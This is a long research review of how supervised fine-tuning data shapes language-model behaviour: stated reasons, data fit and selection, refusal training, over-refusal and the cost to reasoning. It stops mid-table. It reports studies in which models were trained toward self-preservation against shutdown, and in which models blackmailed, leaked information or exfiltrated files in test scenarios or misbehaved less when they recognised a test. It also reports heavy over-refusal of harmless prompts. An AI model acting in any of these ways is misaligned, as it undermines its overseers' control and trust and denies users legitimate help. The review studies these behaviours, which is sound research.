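De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a small version of the idea outside Anthropic. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it for other things, such as gift advice and technical instructions. Boxing every answer stood in for any behaviour that a developer wants in every context. In some runs, each training response also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box. In others, each response began with a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes.

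| Training responses | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| With the stated policy | 94.5% |
| With the stated policy, no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The bottom row shows that the model didn't need direct training to box its answers. Once it had learned to write the policy, it usually followed it. It also boxed its answers outside mathematics when the policy appeared at varying places in the training responses.

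The neutral sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems" produced more than half of the effect, which is harder to explain. Other neutral sentences produced between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Perhaps the model learned to open any response with the sentence, which then cued everything that had followed it in training. If so, stated reasons help partly because they give the model a recognisable passage that carries over to new prompts, whatever the passage says. The policy still did much better than any neutral sentence, so its content mattered too.

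A sentence about boxes is a policy rather than a reason, so the two researchers also tested concern for animals, using the slightly newer Qwen3.5-4B. GPT-4.1 wrote advice on subjects such as food and pest control, then rewrote it to make the moral reasons more explicit. It also wrote a comparison version with the same recommendation but ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the models trained on moral reasons showed more concern for animals than the one trained on practical reasons.

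They found a similar pattern when they trained a model to argue against being shut down. Training responses that gave the most explicit reasons for self-preservation produced the strongest self-preservation in 36 new scenarios. The control responses still contained some arguments for staying in operation, so the experiment compared stronger reasons with weaker ones. The result still suggests that stated reasons strengthen bad behavior as readily as good behavior.

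Research on tool-using agents also casts doubt on filtering by action. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use, some of them adversarial. The model became more likely to leak information in a fictional scenario, and removing the harmful actions from the data did not meaningfully lower the leak rate. Blackmail rates stayed below 3% in every version, too low for a clear comparison. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

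### Responses that fit the model in training

The same correct response can suit one model and not another. The usual measure of fit is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

In the first section's example, "It is Dodoma." had a total loss of 4.93 over five tokens before training, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. After training, the perplexity was 1.2. A value of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

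Harada and colleagues compared many properties of SFT data across 1,070 fine-tuned models, built from 12 base models and ten datasets. The lower a dataset's perplexity under the base model, the more SFT on it tended to improve benchmark scores. Perplexity predicted these gains better than average response length or how closely the training data matched the test's subject. Mathematics data did help with mathematics, but familiar language and structure seemed to matter more broadly.

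This is a correlation across only ten datasets, which differ in many other ways. For instance, the FLAN collection of older language tasks lowered most scores, which may be due to its style as well as its perplexity. All the models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks measured skills. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so values from different model families are not strictly comparable.

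Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested the idea more directly by holding the questions fixed. For about 80,000 questions on code, mathematics and logic, they collected responses from several models and kept those with correct answers. They then selected the responses that the base model itself considered most probable. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, this gave the following averages across tests of coding and mathematics:

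| Responses used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most probable under the student | 41.5 |
| All from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest teacher | 38.8 |
| Original dataset | 36.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 31.7 |

Tripling the number of responses made this student worse. Over 40% of the drop came from one test of solving mathematics problems by writing code, so the larger mixture may have disrupted that particular format. With Mistral-7B, the selected responses scored 36.3 and each of the three alternatives scored 32.7, so the larger set was no better than the original. Neither result supports the idea that adding correct responses always helps.

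Probability is a less precise guide when responses are long, because the average over a whole chain of reasoning includes many tokens that are easy to predict from earlier text. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) proposes scoring each step by its probability given only the text just before it. A 32B student trained on responses selected from three teachers by this local score reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 63.2% with the whole-response score and 71.9% with the best single teacher.

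For alignment, a close fit has a drawback, because the responses that fit a model best are those it would already have given, and the developer wants to change its conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy observed this trade-off when they had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same responses. GPT-4.1's versions instilled concern for animals and self-preservation more strongly, but they also did more damage to the student's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell from about 73% to 67–69% with the student's own rewrites, and to 57–60% with those of GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did no more damage than the student's own, so the cause seems to be unfamiliar writing rather than the strength of the writer.

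They then found a way to reduce the conflict in an experiment closer to real alignment training. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus approached questions through a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make an AI less attached to its own survival. They then tested the model in fictional scenarios where it could commit murder or copy files out of a system without permission.

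| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen's own responses in the same spirit | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts | 69% | 4% |

The mixture included 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts unrelated to philosophy or safety. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not restore accuracy, so the benefit came from Qwen's own writing. De la Fuente and Conmy had to mix the ordinary answers with the alignment data from the start. In an earlier run, they added the ordinary answers only after the alignment training, and accuracy recovered but misbehaviour rose to 41%. Part of the lost accuracy came from questions the model never finished answering, which also happened when win rates fell in the dollar-priced experiment.

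### Choosing which prompts to include

Familiar responses often work best, but developers also get good results by selecting material that is difficult for the student. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues keep the questions and choose among responses, while other methods use the student's loss to choose the questions.

*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* describes a loop of this second kind. In each round, the student answers a set of seed questions, and the researchers compute its loss on its own answers. A high loss means the student gave its own answer a low probability. They pick the 1,000 seeds with the highest loss, have a teacher write a new question and answer modelled on each, and retrain the student on all the data so far. On four reasoning tasks, choosing seeds at random required 33% to 100% more examples to reach the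 same accuracy as the best selection method. Selecting seeds by the student's loss on the correct answers worked less well than selecting them by its loss on its own answers.

A hard seed question often led to an easy one, but sets of hard seeds led to harder sets on average. Two methods that selected seeds for variety did little better than random selection, perhaps because the teacher's rewording already added plenty of random variation. Varied prompts may still matter, because these seeds all came from the same task, whereas the move from test-like scenarios to difficult advice changed the kind of situation. The results also don't transfer directly to conduct, because a model can be confident and wrong about ethics. For example, Sonnet 4 might blackmail someone and have low loss on that response.

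*Optimsyn* avoids such indirect signs of quality by estimating how much each example would improve a chosen test. Suppose that training on an example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\Gamma(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Gamma(z)$ the direction of the update. To a first approximation, the loss on a test example $z'$ changes by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z') \cdot \Gamma(z)$, so an update that points along the test gradient helps. The influence score keeps only the angle between the two and adds it up over $T$ epochs:

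$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \bar\eta_i \cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\bigr).$$

Datasets with higher average scores gave better accuracy after training. Similarity of meaning was a poor guide, because a synthetic example could closely resemble a real one and still change the weights in an unhelpful way. The researchers used the score as a reward to train a model that writes instructions for the generating model. On history questions, an 8B base model reached 57.0% with the resulting data, compared with 52.8% with the best existing dataset.

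The questions used to compute influence came from a separate part of the same history benchmark, which is reasonable for testing knowledge. For alignment, a developer who chose training data to maximise influence on three honeypot scenarios might get the narrow improvement that Kutasov and colleagues got from test-like data. The scenarios used to select the data therefore can't also serve as evidence that the model behaves well in general.

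### How far to trust the honeypot results

Anthropic wrote the data, trained the models and designed the tests behind the figures of 22%, 15%, 3% and 1%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently, and that details of Anthropic's training that they did not record may matter. De la Fuente and Conmy's results make it less likely that the benefit of reasons is unique to Claude. But all their models except Qwen3-32B were small, and the experiment with Qwen3-32B did not compare responses with and without reasons.

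The honeypot average also covers only three scenarios. Repeating each one many times gives a precise rate for that scenario but doesn't show how the model behaves in others. A model could pass the blackmail test and still misbehave in other ways. Case studies published on Anthropic's alignment blog in the summer of 2026 describe frontier models that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human go-between.

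The well-known scenarios may also have become too easy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on several models and got only refusals and unfinished deliberation. It concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of blackmail test trials, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, so the test can no longer show improvement in recent models.

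Low misbehaviour rates might also occur because a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the study that introduced the scenarios, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic finished pretraining both models in the Kutasov experiments before publishing that study, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of these scenarios, although later models' data may.

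A model can notice that a scenario looks contrived even if it has never seen it before, and SFT on tens of thousands of similar scenarios could teach it to behave well whenever it notices. Such a model would improve on the honeypots but not elsewhere, which is what Kutasov and colleagues found with their test-like data. This objection applies less to the difficult advice data, because those conversations don't resemble the honeypots and the model trained on them also did better on the broader assessment. But that assessment is also a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

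## Refusal training on about a thousand examples, and its costs

Models learn to refuse openly harmful requests from very little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The requests in the safety examples came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote them as instructions and wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. Scores for general helpfulness did not drop.

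Bianchi and colleagues found that models refused more harmless prompts as they added safety examples. They tested this on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B refused more than half of 50 such prompts. The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" still complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

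### Why refusal needs so little data

The same refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", fits both a request for a poison and a request for a forged passport, whereas a helpful answer has to be specific to the question. Every refusal in the training data therefore reinforces the same few opening words, and these largely determine the rest of the response. For this reason, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse only the first token of each response in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*.

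The model also doesn't need to learn what harm is. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model without safety training usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but often argued for the claim when instructed to.

*R1-ACT* (In et al., 2025) found the same gap in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 classified 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests about as well as ordinary assistants of similar size, yet they complied with about 80% of harmful requests. With an added sentence in each prompt telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding, compliance fell from 80% to 55% in the 7B model and from 83% to 51% in the 8B model, without any training. The paper concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it while reasoning. Even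 with the added sentence, the models complied with about half of the harmful requests, so prompting can't replace training.

Some reasoning models had also learned to refuse before they were trained to reason. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assistant Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to 17% of 1,000 harmful questions. The rate was 60% after fine-tuning on reasoning problems had turned it into the reasoning model s1.1-32B. Refusal training on such a model may partly restore refusals it had already learned, so it is weak evidence about how many examples a base model needs. Bianchi and colleagues started from base models and needed hundreds of examples.

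### From 40,000 examples to ten

In early 2025, Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models for their paper *SafeChain* and found that none was reliably safe on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 85% of the plain requests but only 63% of the jailbreaks. For a 7B model distilled from it, the figures were 36% and 50%. They then built a dataset, also called SafeChain, of 40,000 examples with long chains of reasoning, keeping only responses that a safety classifier had labeled safe.

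Two much smaller datasets followed within months. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request along with the relevant safety policy, and GPT-4o graded the responses for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and they selected 1,000 of these to balance topics and sources. R1-ACT, a dataset by In and colleagues, has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In each response, the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful, and then either stops or works on an answer.

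A study by In and colleagues compared all three datasets on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it did not comply with.

| Training data | Examples | 7B: harmful, complied | 7B: harmless, refused | 14B: harmful, complied | 14B: harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79% | 0.4% | 75% | 2% |
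| SafeChain | 1,000 | 71% | 2% | 74% | 0% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 70% | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 22% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| R1-ACT | 1,000 | 17% | 30% | 11% | 16% |

With SafeChain, the compliance rate had leveled off by 1,000 examples, but at 70% or more, far above the rates for the other datasets. As In and colleagues point out, SafeChain's filter removes harmful content but doesn't add a step in which the model considers whether to help. The data is also close to what these models would write anyway, much like the filtered transcripts from which Claude Sonnet 4 learned so little.

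SafeChain's examples are also longer than R1-ACT's, averaging 1,052 tokens compared with 171, so the full SafeChain set has nearly 250 times as many tokens.

Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking with a different judge and a slightly different set of tests. STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses from 54% to 94% across five models of 1.5B to 32B parameters. On the 7B model, training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave 93% safe responses, compared with 71% for all of SafeChain. A second set of 1,000 examples, built the same way but with lower grades from GPT-4o, gave 84%. They did not train a model on all 41,000 of their own examples, so their results show the value of better responses more clearly than the effect of quantity.

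Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on just ten examples drawn from STAR-1, R1-ACT and DirectRefusal. In DirectRefusal, a dataset by Huang and colleagues, every response is a short fixed thought followed by a refusal.

| Training data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless prompts refused |
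|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89% | 48% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 70% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 51% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88% | 56% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 19% |

With STAR-1, the safety score had plateaued after ten examples, but over-refusal fell 19 points between ten and 1,000 examples. With R1-ACT, the safety score rose 10 points over the same range and over-refusal fell 37. A developer who tracked only openly harmful requests would have had little reason to train on more than ten STAR-1 examples, and would have released a model that refused 70% of the harmless prompts.

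The content of the extra examples mattered. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full set also includes harmless ones. DirectRefusal repeats one pattern, and training on a hundred times as many examples of it left over-refusal unchanged. The table covers only one sample of ten examples from each dataset, so a different ten might have given quite different results.

### How one-sided data causes over-refusal

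As with the two refusal rules described earlier, refusals alone can't separate harm from alarming words. A small invented model shows what happens to the weights. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be 1 for a request with alarming words and 0 otherwise, and let the log-odds of a refusal be

$$z = b + w_h h + w_s s.$$

If $p$ is the current probability of refusal, then on a training example that ends in a refusal the gradients of the loss are

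$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_h} = (p-1)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_s} = (p-1)\,s.$$

When harmful requests always contain alarming words, the two weights have equal gradients, so they stay equal if they start at zero. Suppose that ordinary harmless examples hold $b$ at −4, where the model refuses 2% of ordinary requests, and that training continues until $z$ is 5 for harmful requests, where it refuses 99%. Each weight is then 4.5. A harmless request with alarming words has $z = -4 + 4.5 = 0.5$, and the model refuses it 62% of the time.

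More refusals don't change this, and neither do more ordinary requests, which contain neither feature. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words does change it, because these examples lower $w_s$ without lowering $w_h$. If enough of them bring $z$ down to −4 for such requests too, $w_s$ returns to zero and $w_h$ has to rise to 9 for the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

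Lu and colleagues measured a similar link in real models. They estimated how much training on one prompt changes a model's prediction for another, and found a strong effect between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The link hardly weakened during SFT. When they repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe with 1,000 refusals, the refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 95% of harmful prompts but refused 34% of XSTest's harmless ones. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 93% and 21%.

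Harmless features of a request can also trigger refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open it and retrieve them legally. They tested a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. Before safety training, it refused 4% of the harmless rewrites. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them, presumably because phrases such as "explain the steps" had always preceded a refusal in training.

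They then compared two sources of harmless training examples, about 22,000 from Alpaca and 248 built from the harmless rewrites.

| Test | Before training | Refusals + 22,000 Alpaca examples | Refusals + 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful, refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
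| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The 248 matched examples worked far better than 22,000 generic ones, as the toy model would predict. The size of the advantage is less certain. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems is unusually bad, and Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals with Alpaca data without losing general helpfulness. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword, which can misclassify responses. Matched examples also helped with RL, but both methods left over-refusal on the hardest prompts above 55%.

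In and colleagues tested the effect of harmless examples by removing them from R1-ACT. Without them, the 7B model refused 78% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With 100 of them, it refused 30%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 17%. The 8B model's over-refusal fell further, from 75% to 12%, while its harmful compliance rose only from 8% to 10%. Wang and colleagues found a milder trade-off when they added 915 matched harmless requests to STAR-1. Averaged over two models, over-refusal fell from 31% to 22%, and safe responses fell from 94% to 90%.

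Adding harmless prompts doesn't always reduce over-refusal much. Lu and colleagues added the XSTest prompts to their SFT data and then tested on OR-Bench, a different set of harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B still refused 41% of them. When they added a stage before SFT that trained the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless ones that only sound harmful differently in its middle layers, over-refusal fell to 15%, and safe responses fell only from 93% to 91%. Response quality also fell slightly, with a judge preferring the resulting model's responses to the ordinary SFT model's in 46% of comparisons.

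### The safety tax

Refusal training can also damage a model's reasoning, which Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain and measured its average accuracy on mathematics and science questions.

| Training data for s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 60% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 56% | 31% |
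| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 32% | 1% |

DirectRefusal, the dataset that worked best for safety, halved the model's accuracy. Its short fixed thoughts may teach the model to stop reasoning early on every kind of question. Experiments by In and colleagues support this explanation. Training a 7B model on refusals without reasoning lowered its accuracy from 73% to 56%, while training it on refusals with R1-ACT's reasoning steps lowered it only to 70%.

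Estimates of the tax vary widely between studies. Wang and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered their five models' scores by an average of 1.1 points, though the 32B model improved slightly. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, its accuracy fell from 58% to 41%, and training on R1-ACT instead lowered it to 21%. They used a learning rate five times as high as in either original study. STAR-1's responses were also probably less familiar to s1.1-7B than to Wang and colleagues' models, which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote the responses.

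Xie and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to training on writing that is unfamiliar to the model. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the training responses in its own words, then trained it on those versions. Rewriting DirectRefusal raised accuracy after training from 19% to 49% but lowered the share of safe responses from 99.5% to 96%. Rewriting R1-ACT raised accuracy from 21% to 42% without reducing safety, and rewriting STAR-1 raised it by only 3 points. These results agree with de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that training a student on its own rewrites reduces its accuracy less than training it on another model's. All three rewritten datasets still left s1.1-7B at least 9 points below its original accuracy.

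Xie and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy in one experiment by using a lighter form of training, a variant of LoRA, to train s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Accuracy ended at 59%, slightly above where it started, and 99% of responses to harmful requests were safe. With the original responses, the same method did not change the safety scores at all, so that run probably had almost no effect on the model. The successful run still shows that a model can learn to refuse without becoming worse at reasoning.

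Using fewer examples also limits the damage. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of unmodified DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 57% to 16%. Ten examples were already enough to make 89% of responses safe, so most of the data increased refusals only slightly while greatly reducing accuracy.

### Harm that the model has to infer

All the safety scores so far come from requests that state the harmful aim, even if a jailbreak disguises it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harmful aims that no single passage states. A model can recognise the harm only by connecting information from different parts of its input. The models tested include a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two safety-trained versions of it, one trained on STAR-1 and the other with a method called SafePath.

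| Model | Safe when the aim was explicit | Safe when the aim had to be inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

The test of explicit requests doesn't distinguish the two safety-trained models, although their scores on inferred harm differ by 27 points. Both kinds of training carried over to inferred harm to some extent, but the STAR-1 version still fulfilled 45% of the inferred harmful aims while refusing more than a third of the harmless prompts. General caution would explain the refusals but not the compliance, so the model's main problem is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. More training on obvious cases can't improve a score of 100%, and it may do little to help the model make that distinction.

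A model could also fail this test because it doesn't understand the aim. Fu and colleagues checked for this in the larger GPT-oss-20b by giving it harmless aims to infer in the same way. It inferred them at least 95% of the time, but when the inputs were long, it responded safely to only about half of the harmful ones. They didn't report this check for the 7B models, so some of those models' safe responses may have come from failing to infer the aim.

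Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its average safe rate on inferred harm from 27% to 80%. Reasoning records from the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggest that longer reasoning helps a model recognize the harm. At the low setting, it usually put the pieces together without noticing that the result was harmful, but it made this mistake much less often as it reasoned for longer. Training on short, fixed refusals gives a model almost no practice at that kind of reasoning. Datasets such as R1-ACT include a judgment of harm in every example, but mostly about requests whose harm is already plain.

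## Skills that keep improving with more examples

Refusals and conversational style usually level off early, but scores in mathematics, programming and tool use often keep rising up to tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A program can check most of the answers in these tasks, so the scores depend much less on a judge's taste. These continued gains are the main evidence against a general plateau in SFT.

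### Format first, reasoning later

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) made an early challenge to the thousand-example view in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on datasets that started at 100 examples. The largest datasets had 7,500 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 2,700 factual questions, many of which required combining two facts, and 10,000 programming tasks. For instruction following, they used either 5,000 examples from the Conifer dataset or 15,000 from Dolly. Some of the data was synthetic and some was human-written.

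On every task, the score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P = aD^{1/b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ give these curves:

| Model and task | Exponent $1/b$ | Effect of each doubling | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
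| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.20 | × 1.15 | 21% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.13 | × 1.09 | 36% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions (Conifer) | 0.08 | × 1.06 | 46% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions (Dolly) | 0.05 | × 1.03 | 38% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | 0.04 | × 1.03 | 33% | 40% |

The mathematics scores followed a similar trend on GSM1K, a newer set of comparable problems, so leaked test answers probably don't explain the rise. But each curve was fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, so the scores may still level off with larger datasets.

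To find out what the models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama-3 8B and 70B. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training sets grew to full size. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore describes the effect of the first hundred examples fairly well, but not that of the thousands that follow.

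### Why a rising score can look flat

A power law also has diminishing returns. On the curve fitted to Mistral's mathematics scores, 100 more examples add 3.1 points after the first 100, 0.6 points after 1,000 and 0.1 points after 7,500. The right-hand half of that curve looks almost level on a graph with a linear horizontal axis, although each doubling of the number of examples still raises the score by 15%.

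Some reports of saturation rest on very short stretches of such a curve. SFT studies of specialised tasks often compare their two largest datasets, which may be nearly the same size. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance changed by about 1% between 9,500 and 10,800 training pairs, and concludes from this that it had saturated. That increase in data is less than a fifth of a doubling, and a power law with an exponent of 0.08, like the Conifer curve in the table, would also rise by 1% over it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software issues that an agent resolved rose from 6.2% with no fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples, and the gains began to flatten beyond 48,000. But 48,000 to 60,000 is only a third of a doubling. Both curves may have been levelling off, but neither comparison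 covers a wide enough range of dataset sizes to show it.

Scores capped at 100% must also level off eventually. The fitted mathematics curve for Llama-3-70B reaches 86% at 7,500 examples and would reach 100% after two more doublings of the number of examples, beyond which the formula is meaningless. Well before that point, the gains in percentage points must shrink even if the model keeps learning at the same rate.

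Using a model as the judge can make the curve of scores against training examples even flatter. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples of general chat and, separately, on 1,000 examples from each of two tasks. They measured accuracy on those tasks and also had GPT-4o choose the better response, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA-trained | Accuracy, task-trained | Judge prefers LIMA-trained | Judge prefers task-trained |
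|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions combining two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred a model that was right only a third as often as the task-trained model. The task-trained model had learned to write terse chains of sub-questions, and the judge apparently liked chattier answers. The judge didn't favor the less accurate model on the factual questions, so judges don't always miss substantive errors.

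This experiment compared two datasets rather than a range of dataset sizes, but it suggests how a judge could create a plateau. Suppose a judge detects only one wrong answer in ten. On the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, wrong answers in mathematics fall from 52% to 38% between 1,000 and 7,500 examples. The share of answers in which the judge detects a mistake falls only from 5.2% to 3.8%, a change too small for most win-rate tests to pick up. If the model's style had stopped changing after 100 examples, its win rate would look flat while its accuracy rose by 14 points.

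### New questions, new wording or new answers

Raghavendra and colleagues mostly used existing datasets. A developer who generates data has to decide what the next example should contain, and that choice can determine whether the curve flattens. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, a study from the data company Scale AI, compared three ways of expanding a set of seed questions. The teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote further answers to the same questions, answered rephrased versions of them, or answered new questions modelled on them. The student was Llama 2 7B Chat. On GSM8K, it reached these accuracies:

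| Seed questions | Synthetic examples | Extra answers | Rephrased questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 25.9% | 27.5% | 26.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 32.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| 100 | 25,000 | 34.2% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 32.1% | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| 7,500 | 100,000 | 65.8% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

With 100 seeds, extra answers and rephrasing both stopped helping after about 25,000 examples, but new questions were still adding more than 3 points per doubling at 100,000. All three columns use the same teacher, student and test, so a researcher who tried only extra answers would have found a plateau at about 34% and missed the much larger gains from new questions. On a test of writing database queries, accuracy from extra answers peaked at 49% with 10,000 examples and fell to 41% with 100,000.

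Chan and colleagues fitted a formula in which repeated use of the same seeds counts for less and less. With $s$ seed questions and $q$ synthetic examples, the number of examples that effectively count is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = s + sR^*\left(1 - e^{-q/(sR^*)}\right).$$

When $q$ is small compared with $sR^*$, the exponential is close to $1 - q/(sR^*)$, so each example counts almost fully. As $q$ grows, the exponential approaches zero and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approaches $s(1+R^*)$. On GSM8K, the fitted $R^*$ was 27 for extra answers, 79 for rephrasing and 386 for new questions. With 100 seeds, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is therefore at most about 2,800, 8,000 and 38,700 respectively, however many examples the teacher writes. New questions had the highest $R^*$ on all three tasks in the study, though rephrasing didn't always beat extra answers. The researchers fitted the formula to the best score reached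 so far at each size, so it can represent a plateau but not the fall in scores on database queries.

New questions take more work to generate, because the teacher has to write both the question and the answer. After accounting for that extra work, extra answers were the better choice for small datasets. With 100 seeds, new questions became the better choice somewhere between 27 and 51 calls per seed. New questions also require a capable model to write them. When Llama 2 7B wrote them instead of a newer model, accuracy fell by about 15%, whereas a weak model could rephrase questions without much loss.

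These results partly conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that new questions generated from existing seeds did no better than extra answers when the datasets were the same size. Their seed sets had about 2,000 questions, and they used at most 32 examples per seed, compared with up to 1,000 in the Scale AI study. Chan and colleagues' formula predicts that new questions have a smaller advantage at such low ratios, but not that the advantage disappears. The harder subject in Guo and colleagues' study therefore probably mattered too, since a teacher model may write sound school arithmetic problems but poor graduate-level ones.

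The evidence from programming is clearer and comes from larger datasets. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on synthetic programming-contest problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. Increasing the number of training problems from 32,000 to 200,000, with one solution each, raised the score from 43.7% to 62.7%, or about 7 points per doubling. The paper also varied the number of problems while keeping the total at 200,000 solutions.

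| Test problems | 25,000 problems, eight solutions each | 200,000 problems, one solution each |
|---|---|---|
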